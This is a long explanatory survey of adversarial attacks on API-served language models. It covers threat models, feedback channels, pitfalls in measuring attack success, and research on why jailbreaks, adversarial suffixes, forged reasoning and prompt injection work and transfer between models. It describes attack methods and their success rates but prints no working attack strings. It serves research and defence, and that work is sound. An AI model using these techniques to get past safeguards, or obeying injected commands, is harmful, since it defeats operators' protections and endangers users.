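# Adversarial attacks on language models through an API

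## What can an attacker with only API access see and do?

A large language model is a program that continues a user's text, one piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which a customer's software sends inputs and receives replies. Developers train these models to decline some requests, and many also put filters around them. An adversarial attack is an attempt to find an input that gets past those restrictions or otherwise makes the model do something its operator or user did not intend.

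*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists work from 2004 on fooling spam filters among the early cases of adversarial attacks. In 2013 two research groups independently showed that someone who can inspect a model can calculate inputs that fool it instead of guessing them. An API customer can't inspect the model, because they see neither its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) nor the machines that run it. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes the usual attacker, who can write any text, read the reply and try again, but has no access to the training data or to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). This attacker can learn about the target only from its replies.

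### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025, *Fun-tuning*).

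Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms. The logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token is its logprob. Adding up the logprobs of all the tokens in a target output and reversing the sign gives the loss of that output:

loss(y given x) = −[ log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁) ]

Here x is the input and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the output. A low loss means a probable output.

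Suppose someone asks a model to name a fruit, and the target reply is "ripe yellow pear". If the three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, the whole reply has a probability of 0.02 and a loss of 0.69 + 1.61 + 1.61 = 3.91, in natural logarithms. A different wording of the question that doubles the probability to 0.04 lowers the loss by 0.69, to 3.22. Doubling from one in a million to two in a million lowers it by exactly the same 0.69. This is what makes the loss so useful to an attacker, since it registers progress long before the target output is likely enough to appear. (Some authors divide by the number of tokens, as *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) does for numerical stability. The pear then has a loss of 1.30 per token.)

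Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to lower the loss of the training text. An attacker instead varies the input and leaves the weights unchanged. Labunets and colleagues write the attack as a minimization problem, in which the attacker looks for the input, among all those they could supply, that gives the target output the lowest loss.

### The landscape, and what a gradient adds

One can picture the loss as a surface, called the optimization landscape, where each point is a possible input and its height is the loss of the target output. The attacker is looking for a low point on this surface.

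An attacker can brighten one pixel of an image slightly and see a small change in the loss. Vassilev and colleagues note that gradient methods apply directly in such a continuous domain. Text, however, is discrete, so no token lies halfway between "pear" and "plum", and swapping one for the other may change the loss by almost any amount. Trying every input is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different inputs of ten tokens each.

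A gradient shows how fast the result of a calculation would change if each number that goes into it moved a little. Language models turn every token into a list of numbers before doing anything else, so gradients exist for text too, even though the attacker can only choose whole tokens. The attacker uses the gradient to pick out, from tens of thousands of possible replacements at each position, the ones that will probably lower the loss. The attacker then tests those, because a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes and predicts the effect of swapping a whole token only roughly. Without a gradient, the attacker has to propose changes more or less blindly and send a query for each one to learn whether it helped. This is slower, but the attacker can still search for a lower loss if the reply contains something that tracks it.

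### What comes back

Services differ a good deal in how much they return. From most to least informative:

| Feedback | What it reveals about a trial input | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The loss, and its slope for every part of the input | White-box |
| Logprobs | Probabilities of some or all candidate tokens | Grey-box |
| Reported training loss | A noisy figure related to the loss | Grey-box |
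| Text alone | One sampled reply | Black-box |
| Blocked or not blocked | A single yes or no | Black-box |

An attacker with only API access cannot compute gradients, because that requires the model's weights. Many APIs do return the log probabilities of tokens (logprobs), which developers ordinarily use to gauge a model's confidence. Labunets and colleagues found that Cohere and GooseAI returned logprobs for the entire vocabulary, OpenAI for the 20 likeliest tokens, and some other providers not at all. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) treats the number returned as a variable ranging from zero to the full vocabulary, and also gives 20 as the usual maximum. This limit matters because the attacker's target output is improbable at the start of a search, so its next token may well rank below twentieth, in which case the API returns no logprob for it. Labunets and colleagues judge that providers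 now return too little information to guide a search effectively.

Training loss is a less obvious leak. Several providers let customers fine-tune a model (train a copy of it further on their own examples) and report the loss to them during training. Labunets and colleagues showed that the losses reported by Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini models gave usable information about the loss an attacker wants to know. They told Google in November 2024, and Google restricted the service's settings in early April 2025.

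An attacker who sees only text has to estimate probabilities from samples, which can take many queries. In the pear example, a logprob would show the increase from 0.02 to 0.04 in a single query. In sampled text, the same increase appears as four pears per hundred replies instead of two, and telling those rates apart reliably (5% false alarms, 80% chance of detection) takes about 1,100 replies to each of the two wordings. If the target's probability is one in a million, neither wording would produce it in any practical number of tries, so the attacker can't tell which wording works better. One common workaround, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, is to have a second model grade each reply and a third propose the next attempt. The grades give the attacker a score that the service doesn't provide.

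A classifier guard is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It typically gives an attacker only one bit of information per query, which is whether the text was blocked. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can evade ordinary classifiers using only their final labels or scores, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure does not carry over to a chat model behind a guard, because the classifiers in question only sort inputs into categories.

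Papers use different names for the same level of access. Vassilev and colleagues define the levels by what the attacker knows about the system, so their black-box attacker may still receive confidence scores. Labunets and colleagues define them by what the system returns, and call an attacker who receives scores grey-box. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* also reserves "black-box" for attackers who receive only text, and says that this matches ordinary use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A "black-box" result may therefore depend on scores that another paper's black-box attacker never receives. The definition based on what the system returns is more useful for attacks through an API, because the attacker uses that output to guide the search.

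Many services also let customers set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, or request several replies at once. Two other routes don't depend on how much access the API gives. An attacker can develop an input on an open model and hope it also works on the target, or try to run a program on the same physical machine as the target.

### Who attacks, and for what

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the customer, who wants help that the developer trained the model to refuse or the operator configured it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests, so it is far more useful to the attacker than one that unlocks a single answer.

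In a prompt injection attack, the customer is the victim. A third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a code file, and the model follows them instead of doing its user's task. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to the model's design, in which instructions and data arrive through the same channel. In the standard example, a user asks an assistant to summarize the latest email, and that email contains an instruction to forward the user's other mail to a stranger.

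Misclassification is the oldest of the goals. The attacker wants a model that sorts content (spam or not, harmful or not) to give the wrong label. The attacker is whoever wrote the content being classified, which means an outsider for a spam filter and the customer again for a guard that screens prompts. Attackers may also want to exhaust the service by making it compute for longer than it should. A customer can do this with inputs that take a lot of computation, and a third party can do it by planting an instruction that sets the model a long task before it answers. Vassilev and colleagues add privacy attacks, which aim to extract training data or the system prompt from a model.

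How much feedback an attacker gets depends on their role. A customer reads every reply, while a third party who plants an injection normally sees nothing of the victim's session. The planted text also has to fit its setting. For example, a calendar entry has to stay short, and a code comment must not break the program. But the third party can also open an account, test the injection on the same model with whatever feedback the provider offers customers, and plant only the finished text. *Fun-tuning* describes an attacker who does this and notes that most vendors let anyone sign up as a developer.

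### Measuring success

Nearly every quantitative claim about these attacks is an attack success rate. To measure it, a researcher takes a set of requests that the model should refuse, runs the attack on each, and allows up to a fixed number of replies per request. A judge, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another model, then checks the replies. The rate is the share of requests for which the judge accepts at least one reply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate is not the share of attacks that worked.

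Whether an attack appears to succeed can depend on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests and scored the results in three ways. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% when a larger model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. The team read the final replies from one target model and found that 31 of 50 had just translated the request back into English. The grader was more lenient than the classifier on another attack, which wraps requests in nested fiction and scored 37.3% with the grader and zero with the classifier.

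Researchers also disagree on what counts as a successful attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* counts partly harmful replies as well as fully harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checks automated judges against 6,642 human labels, counts an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the content is wrong or useless. Even by that generous standard, the judges did little better than chance. One attack, which perturbs a request at random and resamples up to 10,000 times, ranked strongest in one comparison but weakest after the researchers corrected for false positives. The audit understates the judges' overall accuracy because the human labellers saw only replies that an automated judge had already flagged. This excluded plain refusals, which make up most of the output and are easy to classify. However, the flagged replies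 are the ones that determine an attack's reported success rate.

Judge errors also distort comparisons between models. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two equally safe systems (a = 0.5) and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rate can be 60% for one system and 46% for the other if the judge's mix of missed successes and false positives differs between them.

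An attacker can also make many attempts at the same request. If each reply succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K replies is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that varying a model's sampling settings succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for a well-known gradient attack. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the first method had 392 replies per request, while the gradient attack had one. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, 392 replies give a 98% chance of at least one success.

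When the same team reran the experiment with different sampling settings, the success rate for single replies stayed near 20% across most of them, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the odds for many requests but raised them for others from almost zero to a small chance, which can be enough over 49 draws. In another test, the team sent a model 160 plain requests with no attack, 50 times each at a high temperature, and reached an 83% success rate. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, with a somewhat different judge. The 83% should also be discounted because many of the 160 requests are hardly harmful. Of the ten under "political activities", the team found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

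Nguyen and colleagues repeated the exercise on Llama 2 with 50 more plainly harmful requests and an ordinary temperature. With one try at each request, none succeeded according to any of their three judges. With 100 tries at each request, the success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge, and about 42% by the team's own informal reading. The 42% figure is rough, and the model is small and old, but the results suggest that a single refusal doesn't show that a request is safe.

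A reported attack success rate can also be too low. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best single version of an attack fails on some requests where other versions of the same attack succeed. A provider who patches against the best version may therefore still be vulnerable on those requests.

The relevant success rate depends on the attacker. A customer trying to jailbreak a model can discard failures and keep trying until the money runs out or the provider closes the account, so the rate at which at least one of many attempts succeeds comes closest to measuring that risk, provided the judge can recognize responses that really help. A planted prompt injection may be processed only once, by one victim's model, so the one-attempt rate is the relevant figure unless the attacker sends the same email to many people.

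## What does training leave behind that adversarial inputs exploit?

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, including harmful instructions, and has not been trained to refuse. Developers then train it on examples of good replies, and on pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked the better one. This later stage teaches the model to answer as an assistant and to decline some requests. Researchers call the part about refusals safety training, and it covers far fewer kinds of text than pretraining does.

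A model trained to refuse a request still has the knowledge it withholds in its weights. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues on a model trained to avoid toxic language. The model had learned a small adjustment, spread over its layers, that kept it away from toxic output. Lee and colleagues could bring the toxic output back by intervening on the model's internal state. An API customer can't intervene on that state directly, but every input changes it, and some inputs change it enough to prevent a refusal. Researchers have several explanations of how these inputs work.

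### Conflicting aims and gaps in coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes in an early explanation that later work still builds on. The first, "competing objectives", is that training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly as well as for refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second, "mismatched generalization", is that pretraining teaches a model to understand requests in many forms that safety training never covers, so the model has not learned to refuse them in those forms.

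The team tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 by changing one element of an attack at a time. One attack told the model to begin its reply with an eager, compliant sentence. When the team replaced that sentence with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another attack banned the usual wording of refusals, and reversing the ban eliminated harmful replies across the whole test set. A third hid the request in a text encoding that the models had learned in pretraining. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 that the team had adapted from the companies' safety testing.

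These experiments changed prompts and observed replies, so they reveal little about what happens inside a model. The categories are also loose enough that one can usually find a conflict or a gap after an attack has worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported support for the second idea, finding that a model can withstand several kinds of disguise and still fail on inputs further from its safety training than any of those disguises.

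Ball and colleagues looked for the two causes inside four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They recorded activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. For each type of jailbreak, they calculated the average change it made to the activations. They then subtracted that change while the model processed previously successful jailbreaks of every type. On average, no more than 14% of these still succeeded, whichever type the change came from. When they instead subtracted a random list of numbers of the same size, 57% to 71% still succeeded.

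Attacks from both of Wei and colleagues' categories therefore seem to work partly through the same internal mechanism. However, the team left out encoded requests, the clearest case of mismatched generalization, and those may work differently.

### The first few tokens

Refusals tend to begin the same way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama 2's chat version opened 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. They argue that safety training mostly changes these opening tokens.

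The pear example shows why training can easily produce this shortcut. If training lowers the probability of "ripe" from 0.5 to 0.0005, the reply "ripe yellow pear" becomes a thousand times less likely and its loss rises from 3.91 to 10.82. But once "ripe" has appeared, "yellow pear" still follows with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, as before.

Qi and colleagues measured the effect of training with the KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution departs from another:

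KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log [ P(v) / Q(v) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. P comes from the chat model and Q from its base model, and the divergence is zero wherever the two agree. Over a set of harmful answers, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

Two experiments supported this reading. When the team started a base model's reply with a stock refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. The base models had no safety training, so the opening phrase alone was nearly enough to make them look safe. The team also started the Llama 2 chat model's reply with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The share of harmful replies was 42% with five such tokens and 57% with forty.

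Shallow safety training, which mainly affects the first words of a reply, helps explain why attackers target those words. An adversarial suffix is a short, usually unreadable string that an attacker appends to a request. Attackers normally search for a suffix that makes a brief compliant opening more likely, and leave the rest of the answer to the model. Shallow training would also explain why repeated sampling works so well, since one reply that happens to open without a refusal may be enough.

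Researchers disagree somewhat about why the training is shallow. Qi and colleagues attribute it to the training material. People don't write example replies that begin with harmful help and then refuse, and a model that always refuses at once never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalize. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points instead to the training signal, which is stronger for early tokens because every later prediction depends on them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a theorem that if a model tends to continue a text as it began, the gradient stays concentrated on the early positions throughout training, and the later predictions remain close to the base model's. If real models meet the theorem's conditions, more training of the usual kind won't make refusal training less shallow.

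Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After this training, forcing a five-token harmful opening succeeded 3% of the time, down from 42%. The success rate of a gradient-based suffix attack fell proportionally less, from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The shallowness of the original safety training, which mainly affected the first few tokens of a reply, thus accounts for most of the success of forced openings but only part of the success of suffixes.

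Researchers have since deepened safety training in other ways:

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages. In three models, this suppressed the tokens of harmful replies about three times as strongly as standard preference training did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average gain was 2.7-fold.
- *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On harmful requests, the divergence from the base model stays high along the reply, while on ordinary requests it stays low.
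- *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before replying. The effect of training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.

In the last of these, overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe. The critical point has therefore moved and not entirely disappeared, although the training also made the reply harder to redirect. Divergence is an indirect measure. It shows where training changed the predictions, but even a large change at the hundredth token may not survive an input designed to defeat it.

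Output probabilities also do not always reflect the information in a model's activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a simple classifier could detect harmful content from a model's activations deep into a harmful reply, even though this information no longer led the model to refuse. The signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and it became stronger further into the reply.

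### Directions that switch refusals on and off

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a surprisingly simple link between harmful requests and refusals. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions. At each layer, and at several positions just after the instruction, they calculated

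r = (average activation for harmful instructions) − (average activation for harmless instructions)

An activation has thousands of numbers, so r can be pictured as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. For each model, the team picked the candidate that controlled refusals best.

Erasing this direction from all of a model's activations made the model answer requests it had refused. Adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked about the physical benefits of yoga, Gemma replied that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction hardly changed scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so the intervention wasn't just breaking the models. These results are good evidence that the direction is a cause of refusals, not just a correlate.

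Arditi and colleagues leave open what the direction means. It could represent refusal, harm, danger or something that doesn't match any simple concept. Later work also suggests that calling it a "single" direction was too strong. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two other results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different positions in the prompt. A jailbreak could therefore suppress refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal intact.

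An adversarial suffix may have a similar effect to erasing the refusal direction, which an attacker can't do through an API. Arditi and colleagues examined one suffix on one small model and found that it reduced activation along the refusal direction to roughly the level for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length did not.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, checked this on a much larger scale, with 10,000 suffixes for each of four small models. They tested each suffix on requests it had not been optimized for and examined which measurements predicted success. The push away from the refusal direction was the strongest predictor in three of the models. In the fourth, Vicuna, the request's initial alignment with the refusal direction predicted success better. With the other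 measurements at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger was associated with odds of success about 3 times as high in Llama 3.2 and more than 20 times as high in the other models. Similarity in meaning between two requests predicted little.

The measurements and their interactions accounted for between 19% and 69% of the variation, so most of the variation in Llama 3.2 had some other source. Changing the search to reward a larger push also had a modest effect, raising the success rate in Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at best. The refusal direction seems to be part of how a suffix produces a harmful reply, but knowing about it doesn't make a suffix easy to find.

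### Suffixes that capture attention

Arditi and colleagues observed that their suffix diverted attention, the part of a model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The components that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction, but they drew on the suffix instead when it was present.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) built on this observation in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, with experiments on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used gradient search for suffixes. They worked mainly with the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They generated 1,200 suffixes, each optimized for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

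Every chat prompt ends with a few formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. When researchers blocked the flow of information from the adversarial suffix to these tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, almost every attack failed. Blocking the flow from the suffix to other parts of the text only occasionally stopped the attack. Copying the attention output at the closing tokens from successful attacks into failed ones made most of them succeed. The information that the closing tokens receive from the suffix is therefore necessary for the attack and mostly sufficient for it.

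One version of the blocking experiment is directly relevant to the shallow-training account because the team forced the reply to begin compliantly, so the suffix no longer had to produce the opening. Even then, blocking the same path defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. A suffix evidently does more than get the model past its first few words, which fits with the partial protection that Qi and colleagues got from deeper training.

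The suffixes also contributed over 1.5 times as much to the attention output at the final closing token as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate this output more, with a correlation of 0.55. The relation held even among prompts the model refused, so it wasn't a result of the jailbreak succeeding. When Ben-Tov and colleagues scaled down the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's text, success rates in three small models fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%. Scores on ordinary tasks dropped by at most about two percentage points.

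This is the most complete causal evidence for any of the accounts, but it covers only one family of attacks on models with at most 8 billion parameters. Handwritten jailbreaks capture much less of the model's attention and can still work. The tests of the defence also used suffixes from an ordinary search, not ones optimized against it.

### Who is speaking

Special markers divide the text a chat model receives into roles, such as the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools. These roles carry different authority. For example, a model should treat a fetched web page as information, not as a command. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models identify roles mostly by the style of the text. If so, an attacker could make text pass for a more trusted role by imitating its style, even though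 providers control the markers.

To measure this, the team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each role's markers so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. Then they applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening. The probes assigned the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. That probability was 83% without any markers and 85% when the team marked the entire conversation as user text. Across four open models and 200 real conversations, the probes still assigned user-style text a 76% to 88% probability of being user text when it was marked as tool output.

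The team then put forged reasoning, written in the target model's style, into user messages. Six OpenAI models from 2025 had complied with at most 4% of 313 harmful requests, whether the team sent them plainly or with standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, three of the models complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with 17% to 52%. When the team rewrote the forgeries to remove the style but keep the argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Persuasiveness hardly seems to matter, since absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the rate probably didn't fall because rewriting weakened the argument.

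Forgeries that registered more strongly as reasoning also succeeded more often. Success rose from 9% in the group with the weakest signal to 90% in the group with the strongest. These groups pool the original forgeries with the rewritten ones, so the trend partly repeats the comparison between 61% and 10%. In a more independent test, Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command in web pages, varied only the text around it, and gave the pages to an agent (a model that can use tools to carry out tasks). The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most.

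The team probed models with 20 to 120 billion parameters but could not look inside GPT-5, so the explanation for GPT-5's failures is an inference. Role confusion also doesn't obviously explain attacks that use unreadable suffixes, which don't sound like a user or like a model's reasoning.

### A flaw in safety training, or in the handling of context?

Some of these results have little to do with refusals. In an experiment with no harmful content, Ye and colleagues found that the later text appears in a long system prompt, the less it registers as system text, and that inserting system markers doesn't help. A command to upload a file can also be legitimate when it comes from the user and an attack when it comes from a web page. Training a model to recognize harmful content won't help it tell the two cases apart if the words are the same. There is therefore a strong argument that prompt injection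 exploits a weakness in how models represent context.

The argument is less clear for jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) argues that they too exploit representations that many models share, rather than quirks of one model's safety training. Yet when Qi and colleagues trained an existing model on a few hundred safety examples, all three kinds of attack on replies that they tried succeeded less often. How a model represents context may make an attack possible, but safety training clearly affects how much an attacker gains from it.

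### Bugs or fragile features: the older dispute

Researchers have also argued for years over why tiny changes to an image can make a classifier give the wrong label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the changes alter real patterns in the data that people can't see. Many had taken the errors for a defect of the model.

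Their definition uses two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number. It is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, so it helps predict the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to every image. A feature is fragile if it is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a classifier will rely on fragile features whenever they help.

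In the main experiment, the team altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then labelled it as that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new classifier trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. It could not have learned this from the visible content, which no longer matched the labels, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about the classes.

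Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples could have causes other than fragile features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objected that a model should also be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone, and concluded that fragile features fail this test.

A further explanation is superposition, in which networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Suppose a feature switches on when its input exceeds 0.1, and each of 1,000 other features leaks 0.02 into it when active. An ordinary image with three of them active leaks 0.06, which is too little to switch the feature on. An attacker who activates 100 of them at once leaks 2.0, which switches it on. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability in small artificial networks more than tripled as features became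 packed together. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) develops the idea into a general account.

Both sides of the original dispute may be partly right, because adversarial inputs can exploit either patterns in the training data or accidents of a single model. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained several copies of a classifier on the same data from different random starting points. An adversarial image that exploits a pattern in the data should affect the other copies too, while one that exploits an accident of a single copy should not. Very small changes often exploited accidents, and larger ones mostly exploited patterns in the data. Attacks that exploited accidents were also easier to undo. Random cropping, rotation and recolouring restored the correct label for about 86% of images built to avoid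 affecting the other copies, compared with 4.5% of standard adversarial images.

Style fits the definition of a fragile feature well. In ordinary conversations, text that sounds like a user nearly always comes from the user, so style is a useful cue to who is speaking, but an attacker can change it at will. Unreadable suffixes are harder to classify. Some work on hundreds of requests, which suggests that they exploit something more regular than an accident, but that regularity could still be specific to one model's weights.

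### Where the accounts meet and where they part

The accounts mostly describe different stages of the same process. A suffix plausibly captures attention at the end of the prompt, which weakens the refusal direction and makes the model less likely to open with a refusal. Shallow training then does little to stop the rest of the answer. Forged reasoning may start the same process in a different way, by getting the model to treat the forged text as its own conclusions.

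The two explanations, gaps in coverage and competing objectives, differ on whether a jailbreak hides the harm from the model or only keeps the model from refusing once it has recognized the harm. Ball and colleagues found that effective jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of their models, but the size of the drop did not correspond to how well a jailbreak worked. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which suggests that measuring both signals during the same attacks would be a better test. If a gap in coverage is to blame, an encoded request should never produce much of a harmfulness signal. If competing objectives are to blame, the signal should appear but not lead to a refusal.

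Researchers could probe a model that has learned the role markers but has not yet had safety training, to tell whether the flaw lies in safety training or in how models handle context. If it lies in how they handle context, this model should already give more weight to style than to the markers, and a model whose markers an outsider can't imitate should resist injected commands without further training on what to refuse.

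Crawford and colleagues' method would help explain why adversarial suffixes work. A developer could repeat only the safety training, starting from the same base model but shuffling the examples differently, and try the old suffixes on the result. If the suffixes stopped working, that would suggest they exploited accidents of the original run. If they kept working, the developer could repeat pretraining too, which is far more expensive but would show whether the weakness comes from the pretraining text.

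## Why do inputs found on one model work on another?

Trying an adversarial input on a second model is a simple way to check whether the input exploits a quirk of the first. If it also works on the second model, researchers say it transfers. Transfer is especially useful to attackers who have only API access to the target. They can download a model they can inspect, called a surrogate, and optimize an input on it instead, with gradients and as many tries as they like. They then send the target only the finished text, so the target's provider never sees the failed attempts.

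### Suffixes from small open models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient and used it to look for a single suffix that would work on many requests and several models at once. The search lowered the combined loss of a compliant opening sentence over 25 harmful requests and two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model. Another run added two sizes of a second open model, Guanaco. The team then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with these success rates in per cent:

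| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the last row, the attacker gets four tries at each request. The scoring for PaLM 2 favors the attacker even more, because the team sampled eight replies per suffix and counted a success if any reply complied.

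During the first half of the search, the inputs worked increasingly often on the closed models. After that they worked less often, even though the loss on the open models kept improving. The later steps probably fitted the inputs to details of the open models that the closed models didn't share.

Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which made it a rough copy of GPT-3.5, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this partly explained their results. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and earlier work on images had found that attacks transfer well between a model and its distilled copy. The table fits this explanation only loosely, since the Vicuna suffixes raised the success rate by 32.5 points on GPT-3.5 and by nearly as much, 26.5 points, on GPT-4. As a better test, the team proposed distilling other closed models in the same way and seeing whether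 attacks on them improved.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) optimized new suffixes on the same surrogates and measured how much these raised the attack success rate on 13 open models. Some models, such as MPT, were vulnerable, but the average increase was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling, all of which were trained on pairs of better and worse replies. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

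Part of the problem was that the search rarely found a good suffix for these models. Three suffixes optimized directly on the larger Llama 2 raised the attack success rate on that model by only four points on average. Meade and colleagues did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

A newer version of the search produced a similar pattern. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that a suffix from Vicuna succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, while rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were low. Distillation could explain this contrast, but so could better safety training or a provider quietly blocking such suffixes. Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions from closed models partly because providers may do this kind of blocking.

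### Measuring how alike two models are

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a general rule for when jailbreaks transfer between models. They gave the same 10,329 adversarial inputs (33 jailbreak strategies applied to 313 harmful requests) to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They collected ten replies to each input from each model, more than two million in all, and a judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

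An input's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and the input counts as a success if its highest score is above 0.5. An input that scores 0.9 once and zero nine times therefore succeeds with a strength of only 0.09.

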